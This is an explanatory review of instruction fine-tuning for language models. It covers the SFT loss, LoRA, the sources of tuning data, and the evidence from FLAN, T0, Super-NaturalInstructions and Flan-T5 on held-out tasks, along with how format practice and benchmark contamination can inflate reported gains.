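# Instruction fine-tuning of language models: the evidence on new tasks, factual accuracy and control

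## How instruction fine-tuning works and what has been claimed for it

Instruction fine-tuning turns a language model that continues text into one that answers requests. The developer starts with a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of general text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and trains it further on written prompts paired with good responses. Most chat assistants have been trained this way. Researchers have claimed that it helps models handle tasks that were absent from the tuning data, make fewer things up, and do more of what the user asked.

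Nathan Lambert's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter in the RLHF Book illustrates the change with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since such questions often come in lists. A tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of its tuned model InstructGPT, gives a real example. The prompt was to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, the base model, produced four more requests of the same kind, on gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT gave one sentence about people who went to the moon and sent back pictures. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 treats a prompt like text on a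 random webpage and continues the pattern.

A base model that fails in this way may still have learned the fact. Given "The capital of France is", it will very likely continue with "Paris". Users of GPT-3 got answers by writing prompts like this or by putting a few worked examples before the question (few-shot prompting). Giving an instruction with no examples is called zero-shot prompting. So when a tuned model does better on instructions without examples, it may have gained knowledge or skill, or it may only have changed the kind of text it produces after a question. Much of the later research is about distinguishing these two possibilities.

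### From a prompt–response pair to a training step

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given target responses. Instruction tuning is SFT on examples from many tasks, where each example pairs an instruction in ordinary language with a target response.

Software first uses a chat template to turn each pair into a single run of tokens. The template puts markers before and after the prompt to open and close the user's turn, then does the same with the response for the assistant's turn. When someone uses the finished model, the application supplies everything up to and including the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there, one token at a time. In training, the model also learns to produce the closing marker, which ends its reply. To show this, Lambert suggests tuning the one-billion-parameter base model of the OLMo 2 family on No Robots,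 a small set of human-written responses, and printing samples along the way. The early samples ramble, repeat the question and contain broken versions of the template's markers. After hundreds of training steps, the same prompts get short answers that end where they should.

The loss, the number that training pushes down, is the same cross-entropy that developers use in pretraining. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training tool, gives the formula. For a prompt x and a response of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, it comes to

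L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Each term takes the earlier tokens from the target response, even where the model would have written something else. Reinforcement learning differs here, because there the model trains on responses of its own.

For example, suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France in one word and the target response is the single token "Paris". The base model gives that token a probability of 0.02, because most of its probability lies on tokens that would begin another question. The loss is −ln 0.02 = 3.91. Training adjusts the weights to make the target more likely. After enough steps on this and similar pairs, the probability rises to 0.60 and the loss falls to −ln 0.60 = 0.51. For a longer response, the loss adds up one such term for each token.

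The loss doesn't measure whether the target answer is true. If the target had been "Lyon", the same rise in its probability would have reduced the loss by the same amount. The loss also can't show whether a model has learned a fact or only that a question calls for an answer. It is an imperfect guide even to which answers people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, that their SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by validation loss. They trained for 16 passes anyway because the extra training improved human ratings.

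The sum includes only response tokens. The model still processes the prompt as context, but prompt tokens add nothing to the loss. Hugging Face's tool works this way by default when the data come as prompts and completions. Sebastian Raschka explains the reason with the example of a record that has 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens. About 95 per cent of the terms in a loss over the full sequence would come from the prompt, so the model would mostly be learning to write users' requests.

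### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning every weight in the model can change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Where the base model has a weight matrix W, the tuned model uses

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

Here r, the rank, is a small whole number, A has r rows, B has r columns, and α is a constant that sets the scale. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together have about 131,000, less than 1 per cent as many. B starts as all zeros, so the model is identical to the base model when training begins.

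Findings from studies that use LoRA do not necessarily apply to full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every setting. The methods did equally well on small to medium-sized instruction-tuning datasets. LoRA did worse when the dataset was too large for the capacity of the added matrices, when the matrices were added only to the attention layers, and in some cases when each step used a large batch of examples. It also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did.

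A poor choice of learning rate can determine the result of a comparison between full fine-tuning and LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on classifiers that pick out unsafe prompts. Full fine-tuning scored 84.63 per cent and LoRA 82.57 per cent at learning rates that the researchers had fixed in advance. Both rates were four times too high, which lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. Full fine-tuning's lead may therefore be due more to the learning rates than to the method.

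LoRA and full fine-tuning can also change a model's weights differently even when the resulting models score equally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, analyzed the weight matrices with singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of simple components ordered by size, and found that the two methods left very different structures. A finding about how one method changes a model's weights therefore needs checking under the other.

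### Where the pairs come from

The first instruction-tuning datasets were built from existing research benchmarks. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected the instructions that researchers had written for paid annotators and split them into 61 small tasks with 193,000 examples. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten templates for each of 62 public datasets. They called their method instruction tuning and their model FLAN. Each template turns a dataset example into an instruction. For translation, the prompt might be "Please translate this sentence to French" followed by the English sentence, and the response is the French sentence already in the dataset. For classification tasks, they also listed the permitted answers at the end of the prompt.

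Benchmarks rewritten as instructions cost little and come with answers that a program can mark, but they are rather unlike the conversations on which developers train assistants today. Many of the responses are a single word or label, thousands of prompts share a handful of wordings, and the tasks are mostly ones that researchers could score automatically. By contrast, about 57 per cent of the prompts that OpenAI's models received asked for open-ended writing, according to Ouyang and colleagues. A gain on rewritten benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved as a chat assistant, and vice versa.

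OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the responses in InstructGPT's SFT dataset. The dataset had about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors. Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT's release, human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples gave the best results available. On most tasks, large sets of model-written responses now work better.

That third source is much larger. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open model from NVIDIA, lists 1.8 million mathematics responses that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote with the help of Python, and another 1.9 million that its variant DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale wrote without tools. Both DeepSeek models had already been through reinforcement learning. By imitating their responses, the new model picks up some of what that training produced before its own reinforcement learning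 begins.

### The place of SFT in a 2026 pipeline

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage after pretraining. Preference training comes later and uses judgements of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network is trained to predict those judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that this network scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judgements, without the second network. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgements with a program that checks the model's own response, for instance by running its code, and rewards the model if the response passes.

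InstructGPT was trained with SFT and then RLHF. Yang and colleagues use a longer pipeline. Its SFT stage covers mathematics, code, science, tool use, safety and general chat, and the model performs best after about one and a half passes through the data. Later stages include reinforcement learning in several domains, RLHF, and reinforcement learning on software engineering. In a distillation stage, the model also learns from the strongest intermediate version in each domain.

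Comparing a released "instruct" model with its base model shows the combined effect of all the training stages, so it cannot isolate the effect of SFT. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, use the name "InstructGPT" for the model after RLHF and label the SFT version separately. OpenAI's claims about InstructGPT are therefore not about SFT alone.

The choice of starting model can also make a comparison misleading. Thinking Machines used a Llama model for its main reinforcement-learning tests because the pretraining data of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 already included material that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to measure what later training adds. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) describes SFT as the adaptation of a pretrained model, but its "base model" is Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already instruction-tuned. The experiments therefore measure the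 effect of more SFT on a tuned model. A clean test needs a true base model and a copy that the developer saved directly after SFT, before any other changes.

### The three claims

The oldest claim is that instruction fine-tuning helps models perform new tasks. Mishra and colleagues wanted to build a model that learns a new task from the instructions that define it. They formally defined a test that divides tasks into a seen set and an unseen set that don't overlap. The model is trained on instructions, inputs and outputs from the seen set, then judged on its output when given an instruction and an input from the unseen set. Conventional tests hold back only new inputs for tasks the model was trained on. Wei and colleagues wrote that instruction tuning "substantially improves zero-shot performance on unseen tasks". Sanh, Webson and colleagues, who built a similar model called T0, made the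 claim in the title of their paper, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021).

To show that instruction fine-tuning improves performance on new tasks, researchers have to test the tuned model on held-out tasks, which are kept out of the tuning data, and compare it with the untuned base model. The result depends heavily on what counts as a different task. The 61 tasks of Mishra and colleagues include 13 kinds of question generation, so a random split leaves tasks similar to the test tasks in the training set. They also ran stricter splits that removed a whole category or source dataset from the training set. Researchers also need a control model trained on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions, because practice with the answer format could otherwise account for the gain. The test items should also be absent from the pretraining text.

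OpenAI wrote that the InstructGPT models "make up facts less often" than GPT-3. It based this on two measurements. The first was hallucination on tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the input. The second was TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around false beliefs that people commonly repeat. Neither is a general test of parametric knowledge, the facts that a model can recall from its weights without looking anything up. To support a broader claim about factual accuracy, a study has to count correct answers as well as false ones, because a model that declines to answer more often, or writes less, will make fewer errors even if it can't recall any more facts. The study should also report calibration, the match between the model's confidence and how often it is right.

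OpenAI gave a reason to expect this training to add little new knowledge. It said the procedure "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining. SFT alone used even less compute. Ouyang and colleagues reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, against 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3, or about 0.13 per cent. The strong form of this view, now called the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that pretraining supplies nearly all knowledge and ability, and tuning mainly selects the form of the response. If this is right, SFT can improve accuracy mostly by drawing out knowledge the model already has or by teaching it when not to answer.

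On control, the claim was that InstructGPT is "much better at following instructions than GPT-3". Ouyang and colleagues made this more concrete by asking labellers whether an output kept to explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. A general preference for the tuned model's replies would be poor evidence of control, because a rater may like a reply for its tone. Better tests of controllability set requirements that a program can check, such as a word count or an output format, and compare the base model, the SFT version and the final model on the same prompts. In-context steerability needs separate tests in which the prompt conflicts with the model's habits, such as when it includes a document that contradicts what the model learned in pretraining, or examples that use labels in an unusual way. A model could get better at meeting word counts but worse on these tests, because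 training on one style of good response also strengthens that style as a default.

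## Tests on tasks kept out of training

Cross-task generalisation is better performance on held-out tasks that results from training on other tasks. Most of the evidence for it comes from experiments that Google, Meta and academic groups published between 2021 and 2023. The researchers all kept some tasks out of training, but they separated seen from unseen tasks in different ways, which affects the results considerably.

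### FLAN

Wei and colleagues started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted their 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis or natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from the same cluster, so they tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested. "FLAN" in their results therefore refers to a set of models, each tuned with a different cluster left out. When two clusters were very similar, they left out both, so the model tested on inference had not trained on paraphrase datasets either.

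With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Wei and colleagues got this figure by using the instruction template that scored best on a development set, a batch of labelled examples reserved for such choices. Someone with a new task has no such batch, and the choice of template can matter. On CB, a small inference test, the templates averaged 64.1 per cent, while the chosen one scored 83.9.

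GPT-3 is also a different base model, so the comparison with LaMDA-PT is more informative. On OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, tuning raised accuracy from 41.8 to 77.4 per cent, averaged over templates. On RTE, another inference test, accuracy rose from 73.3 to 78.3 per cent.

The base model's scores with a few worked examples in the prompt help explain such gains. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, LaMDA-PT got 18.4 per cent right with no examples and 55.1 per cent with ten. Its tuned version, FLAN, got 55.0 per cent with none. In French-to-English translation, LaMDA-PT scored 7.2 with no examples and 34.7 with five on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while FLAN scored 35.5 with none. On these tasks, the base model seems to have already had the ability, and tuning, like the examples, made the task clear to it.

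The results were different on ANLI R1, a set of hard inference problems. Five examples did not improve LaMDA-PT's score (39.6 per cent without them, 39.0 with them), but FLAN reached 47.7. Tuning on other tasks either taught the model something or brought out an ability that five examples could not.

Instruction tuning did not help on some tasks. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven datasets of commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to). The score on StoryCloze, where the model picks the ending of a short story, rose from 79.5 to 92.2 per cent, but Winogrande fell from 68.3 to 67.3 and HellaSwag from 57.0 to 56.4. Wei and colleagues explain that instructions are largely redundant on tasks like these because the model only has to finish a piece of text, as it did in pretraining. Sanh and colleagues tested this on their model T0 by deleting the instructions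 from the prompts. T0's median score on HellaSwag rose from 33.65 to 57.93 per cent, but its score on Winogrande barely changed, so the explanation fits HellaSwag but not Winogrande.

Wei and colleagues repeated the training without instructions, an ablation meant to separate the effect of instructions from that of practice. One version of the model trained on bare inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. Another saw the name of the task and dataset before each input. On four held-out clusters, FLAN averaged 55.2 points and the bare version 37.3. The version with names averaged 46.6 when tested with ordinary instructions and 47.0 when tested with names.

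The bare version was at a disadvantage because it first saw instructions in the test. The version given dataset names, which scored 47.0, is a fairer control because its training and test prompts match, although the name of an unfamiliar dataset gives a model less information than a sentence explaining the task. Instructions probably helped beyond practice on the training tasks, but the 8-point gap is only a rough estimate of how much. The gap also doesn't show whether the model used the meaning of the instructions, which other researchers tested by corrupting them.

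### T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* tested a single model, T0, on all the held-out tasks. T0 starts from an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an encoder–decoder model in which one part of the network reads the whole prompt and another writes the response. Sanh and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 tasks by format rather than by the skill required, because a label like "commonsense" covers anything from grade-school science to American cultural norms. They held out inference, coreference, word sense disambiguation and sentence completion, the last partly because it might be too similar to inference.

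Sanh and colleagues reported T0's median score across all the prompts for each dataset, rather than its score on the best one. T0 still matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. It also beat its untuned base model on all 11, with both models given the same prompts. This comparison is cleaner than FLAN's, because Wei and colleagues gave FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, the prompts that OpenAI had written for GPT-3.

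In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) expanded the collection of 61 tasks by Mishra and colleagues to 1,616. Their 88 contributors covered 76 types of task and 55 languages. The task definitions average 57 words, compared with 8 in FLAN. They set aside 12 whole categories for testing, with 119 tasks in English and 35 in other languages. They also removed every training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, since otherwise a model could train on a passage in one task and be tested on it in another. That left 757 English tasks for training.

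Their model, Tk-Instruct, is another version of T5 with 11 billion parameters. Its prompts contain a definition of the task and two solved examples, so the test is few-shot. Tk-Instruct writes out its answers, whereas Sanh and colleagues had T0 choose between listed answers by comparing their probabilities. The score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer matches the words of a reference answer in the same order. On the English tasks, untuned T5 scored 30.2, hardly better than copying the answer of a random example from the prompt (28.5). Tk-Instruct scored 62.0, GPT-3 45.0 and InstructGPT 52.1, but Wang, Mishra and colleagues couldn't tell whether OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on some of the same tasks.

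### More tasks and larger models

All these groups found that training on more tasks improved results on held-out ones. FLAN's scores were still rising when Wei and colleagues added the seventh training cluster, though the sentiment analysis cluster added almost nothing. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the held-out average by almost 10 per cent. When Sanh and colleagues increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then 55, the median score rose at both steps on all five datasets they could still test.

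Google followed FLAN with a collection of 1,836 tasks, which it used to tune both T5 and the much larger PaLM. Flan-PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, achieved the record scores. The controlled experiments used Flan-T5, which comes in five sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters (*Transformer models*, 2023). In *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues tuned T5 at each size on random subsets of 8 tasks, then 25, and so on up to the full set. They tested the models on MMLU, a held-out exam in 57 subjects.

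MMLU scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Only the smallest model's scores peaked before the full set was used. On tasks that were in the training data, scores peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, though less in larger models. Tk-Instruct's scores showed the same logarithmic growth up to 757 tasks, but adding more examples of each task stopped helping after 64. Its scores also rose steadily with model size. A 780-million-parameter version trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as a 3-billion-parameter version trained on 128 tasks (48.4).

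The number of training tasks is an unreliable guide to performance on new ones, however. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) tuned Meta's OPT models on a collection similar in size to Google's. Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94 per cent of its tasks are also in Google's. Yet Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters scored 50.3 per cent on MMLU without examples in the prompt, while OPT-IML with 175 billion scored 49.1. The base models differ, and Longpre and colleagues suspect that the way each team wrote its prompts matters too. Google also reversed some tasks, giving the model an answer and training it to write the question. When Longpre and colleagues left these reversed tasks out, the MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7, but the average on tasks in the training data stayed at 73.8, so testing only on familiar tasks would not have shown the benefit of including them.

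Iyer and colleagues tested the effects of adding tasks and adding categories separately. Increasing the number of training tasks from 16 to 1,024 improved the 30-billion-parameter model's scores on held-out tasks but made no difference on tasks that were always in the training set. Adding categories improved held-out scores when the prompt contained no examples, but with five examples the results were mixed and tended to fall. The smallest training set in the category experiment already had 673 tasks from four categories, so there may have been little left to gain.

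### The distance to supervised training

Wang, Mishra and colleagues estimated a rough upper limit for these tests by tuning T5 on 1,000 examples of each English test task. That model scored 74.3, so Tk-Instruct closed a little over 70 per cent of the gap between the untuned model and this limit.

The gap is much larger in other tests. In *InstructDial*, Gupta, Jiao and colleagues (2022) tuned a 406-million-parameter model on dialogue tasks and held out six others. Their starting model had already been tuned in a similar way to T0, so its scores aren't those of a base model. To set an upper limit, they added 5,000 examples of each test task to the training data.

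| Held-out test | Starting model | After tuning on other tasks | After training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 84.7 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| Wei and colleagues: OpenbookQA | 41.8 | 77.4 | 85.4 |
| Wei and colleagues: RTE | 73.3 | 78.3 | 92.5 |
| Wang, Mishra and colleagues: 119 English tasks (ROUGE-L) | 30.2 | 62.0 | 74.3 |
| Gupta and colleagues: choosing the most relevant reply | 22.2 | 66.7 | 90.7 |
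| Gupta and colleagues: relation between two speakers | 6.3 | 17.8 | 62.7 |
| Gupta and colleagues: whether evidence supports a reply | 33.7 | 35.6 | 77.4 |

Scores are percentages of correct answers unless the table names another measure. In the FLAN rows, the last column shows the scores of smaller models that other researchers had trained on the task. For RTE, the smaller model was a T5 with 11 billion parameters, about a twelfth of FLAN's size.

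An average score over many tasks hides how much the tasks differ in their need for task-specific training. Sentiment analysis needs almost none, perhaps because a capable model needs only the instruction. By contrast, on the task in the last row, tuning on other dialogue tasks left the model near the one-in-three score expected from guessing, but 5,000 examples of the task raised its score to 77.4 per cent.

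Instruction tuning can still be useful when the developer has examples of the target task. Longpre and colleagues found that Flan-T5 learned such tasks faster than T5 and ended with higher scores. On a few tasks with little training data, Flan-T5 without further tuning beat a T5 that had trained on the task.

### What counts as unseen

An "unseen" task can be a new dataset for a familiar kind of task, a new kind of task, or a familiar task in new words. Researchers sometimes classify the same test differently. Longpre and colleagues call MMLU held out because their training data did not include it, while Iyer and colleagues list it among unseen tasks from categories that their model had trained on.

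In an *OPT-IML* experiment, training on more data from one collection helped much more on unseen tasks from familiar categories than on tasks from new ones. Iyer and colleagues varied the mix of training data but kept the number of steps fixed. Super-NaturalInstructions supplied 71 per cent of the examples in one run and 25 per cent in another. They then tested both models, without examples in the prompt, on tasks from that collection that neither had seen. The model with the larger share scored 69.3 on tasks from familiar categories, compared with 59.7 for the other. On tasks from entirely new categories, the scores were 52.4 and 51.1.

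More of this training data therefore appears to help a lot if an unseen task means a new dataset, but hardly at all if it means a new category of task. The shares of other sources changed as well, so the 10-point difference is not due to Super-NaturalInstructions alone. But the pattern is similar across all ten mixes that Iyer and colleagues tried. Scores ranged from 59.7 to 69.3 on new tasks in familiar categories, but only from 51.0 to 54.5 on tasks in new categories.

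A change of wording can have an even larger effect. Wang, Mishra and colleagues ran T0 on their 119 English tasks, and it scored 32.3, only 2.1 points above untuned T5. They suspect that their instructions were too different in style from T0's training prompts. Iyer and colleagues illustrate the difference with an item from COPA, a test of cause and effect, in which someone sets off a bomb. In the prompts that T0's developers drew on, the item is a one-line exercise in choosing the more plausible alternative, and the correct response is the sentence "The bomb exploded." In Super-NaturalInstructions, a paragraph describes the task and the input format, and the correct response is the digit 1.

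T0 generalises well to new tasks in its developers' own tests but barely in this one. The two tests also differ in tasks and scoring, so wording may not fully explain the gap. Tk-Instruct provides a more controlled result. A 3-billion-parameter version trained on prompts with two examples and no definition scored 49.3 on new tasks with the same kind of prompt, but 22.4 when the prompts had a definition and no examples. A version trained on definitions scored 45.0 on those prompts. Training on definitions and examples together made the model much less sensitive to which of them a prompt contained.

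### Why tuning harmed FLAN's smaller models

Wei and colleagues also tuned base models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion and 68 billion parameters. On held-out tasks, tuning helped the 68- and 137-billion-parameter models and harmed the three smaller ones. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks fills a small model's capacity, while a larger model also has room to learn how to follow instructions in general.

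Later results make it hard to accept that 40 tasks could use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter version of T0 improved on its base model, and the 250-million-parameter Flan-T5 was still gaining on MMLU at 1,836 tasks. Limited capacity may well explain why the 80-million-parameter Flan-T5 peaked early.

Sanh and colleagues proposed two other reasons but tested neither. One is that T0's base model, T5, learned in pretraining to fill in missing stretches of text (masked language modelling), whereas FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, learned to predict the next token. The other is that T0's prompts are longer and more varied than FLAN's.

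*What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares models with different architectures and objectives that were pretrained on the same text and then fine-tuned in the same way as T0. Before fine-tuning, the best was a decoder-only model (one without T5's separate part for reading the input) trained to predict the next token. After fine-tuning, the best was an encoder–decoder trained to fill in missing text. It had 11 billion parameters and the others had 4.8 billion, but they took similar amounts of compute to pretrain.

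In a further experiment, they removed this difference in size. They pretrained a decoder-only model on next-token prediction, then switched it to filling in missing text for the last 51 billion of 219 billion tokens. After tuning, it clearly beat a model of the same size that had predicted the next token throughout pretraining. The pretraining objective therefore affects how well a tuned model handles new tasks, but it is still unknown whether the objective can turn a gain into a loss, as in FLAN.

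The evidence is mixed on whether training with more varied prompts helps. Sanh and colleagues found that more prompts per dataset usually raised T0's held-out scores, but in FLAN, going from one template to ten made almost no difference. Longpre and colleagues saw a large effect from mixing prompts with and without examples. When they left the prompts with examples out of training, a 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 47.3 zero-shot and from 52.4 to 38.7 few-shot.

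Different baselines may also explain part of the disagreement between the two teams. T0's base model was tested on the same instructions as T0. Wang, Roberts and colleagues found that untuned models do little better than chance on those prompts, with the best scoring 42.4 per cent where guessing gives about 41.7. Wei and colleagues tested FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, on GPT-3's prompts, which resemble ordinary text and suit an untuned model better. If they did the same for their smaller models, FLAN's baseline was higher than T0's, and tuning could appear to harm a small model in one test and improve the same model in the other.

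None of these experiments repeats the 8-billion-parameter FLAN run with only one factor changed, so they can't show how much each factor contributed. But they do show that instruction tuning can help models that aren't very large. FLAN's size threshold applies to the family of base models, training data and test method it used, not to instruction tuning in general.

### What a held-out test can establish

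When T0 and Tk-Instruct score higher than untuned T5 on held-out tasks, the gain is due to the tuning, because the models differ in little else and get the same prompts. Comparisons with GPT-3 or InstructGPT don't isolate the effect of tuning, because the base model, size and training data all differ.

A held-out test can't show whether the model gained a skill or only learned to treat a prompt as a request. Sanh and colleagues explicitly declined to say why training on prompts helps. An easy way to separate the two possibilities is to compare the tuned model with the base model given worked examples, and in FLAN the result varied by task. Even with a strict split by category, a model can score well for other reasons, such as answer formats that recur across categories or test items that leaked into the pretraining text.

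Like other rewritten benchmarks, these tests are also weak evidence about chat assistants. Wang, Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that even their much larger collection is skewed towards English and short responses.

Testing a model on tasks kept out of training depends on knowing what was in the training data. Wei, Sanh and their colleagues could remove a category of tasks and train again. Outside researchers can't do this with a commercial model whose developer keeps the data private, and they can't be sure that any task is new to it.

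## Re-examining the benchmark gains: familiar formats, leaked items and reworded prompts

A tuned model can do better on an unseen task without having learned much about it. It may have learned the answer format from other tasks, trained on close copies of the test items, or been tested with prompts that resemble its training prompts. Even FLAN's held-out clusters don't fully rule out any of these. Researchers have since tested each explanation, mostly on models with public weights or training data.

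### Practice on the test's format

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean any training choice based on knowledge of the tests, such as adding instruction data to pretraining. The model need not see any test items. For example, each MMLU question has four lettered answers, and a model can get better at this format by practising on other multiple-choice exams.

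They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained after November 2023 did better than older ones with the same pretraining compute. To measure the gap, they fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

where A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, r is the score expected from guessing, and cₑ marks the amount of compute at which scores start to rise above guessing. The slope α and the noise ε complete the fit. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of a newer model at equal compute. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

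They then trained every model further on the same data, going through it three times. For MMLU, the data consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Afterwards, they repeated the tests and the fit. If the newer models led only because they had already been trained on similar data, the extra training should help the older models more and close the gap. The gap closed almost completely on MMLU and GSM8K, but not on every test.

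| Models and test | Gap between newer and older models (points) | Gap after the same extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Base models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Base models, MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Base models, MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Instruct and chat models, MMLU | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Instruct and chat models, GSM8K | 15.4 | 2.7 |

MMLU Pro has ten answer choices per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four choices, the gap after training was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant.

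Changing the test's format is a more direct check. In a cloze test, the model sees the question without the list of answers, and the evaluator takes the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. On ARC's science questions, newer and older models differed by 0.1 points in the cloze format and by 12.0 when the prompt listed the answers. On MMLU, the gap was 0.8 points in the cloze format and 6.8 in the usual multiple-choice format. The newer models were apparently better at multiple-choice questions without knowing more. Leaked test items are an unlikely explanation, since a memorised answer should help in both formats.

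The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on hundreds of thousands of solved problems can teach a model some mathematics as well as how to set out an answer. So although the older models could catch up after a little training, the newer models' lead may not have been only a matter of format.

These comparisons also don't measure how much of the gain from instruction tuning comes from practice, because the researchers compared the 36 instruct and chat models with each other, not with their base models. In an experiment that comes closer, they ran a single pass of SFT on older base models with the multiple-choice data. This raised MMLU scores by 8.6 points, although none of the questions came from MMLU. That counts as a gain on a held-out task by the usual definition, but given the cloze results, much of it is probably skill with multiple-choice questions. The same may be true of Flan-T5's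 gains on MMLU, because its training data included many multiple-choice prompts.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared fine-tuned models with their own base model. They replaced the extra supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning, because the result of extra SFT depends heavily on the data. When they tuned one small model on 1,000 examples, its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four sources the examples came from. In the reinforcement learning method, the model first trains on one question with its answer. It then trains on the test questions without their answers, and is rewarded for attempts that agree with the majority of its own attempts.

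In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After the adjustment, the average gap nearly vanished. Llama models showed a similar pattern. Many of the fine-tuned versions had been through reinforcement learning, so the 27 points are not the effect of SFT alone. Wang and Heckel repeated the adjustment on half of the MATH500 questions and got almost the same accuracy on the other half, so the models hadn't just fitted the particular questions they trained on. But the adjustment might also have taught them some mathematics, which would produce the same result.

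DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on responses from a stronger reasoning model, kept a consistent lead over the base model. Wang and Heckel conclude that such training can improve reasoning itself.

### Near-copies of test items

Small tuning datasets are easy to search for leaked tasks. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, looked for examples of 16 classification tasks in the tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA. They found 33 examples of the inference test RTE in Vicuna's data, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher on RTE than LLaMA. However, Alpaca gained 24.2 points on CREPE, a task for which they found no examples. Leaked examples may have contributed to some of the gains but can't easily explain all of them.

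A search for matching wording will miss a training item that poses the same problem as a test item in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such an item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They searched all the post-training datasets and 1 per cent of the pretraining mix of Olmo 3, an open model. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and asked a language model to judge the closest matches.

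They found semantic duplicates in the training data for 76 per cent of the test problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different function that does the same thing. The filters that developers normally use to remove test items mainly detect shared strings of text, and no single filter caught more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates.

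The MBPP figure partly reflects how simple the problems are, since any large collection of Python code probably includes a function that flattens a list. Easier CodeForces problems were also more likely to have duplicates.

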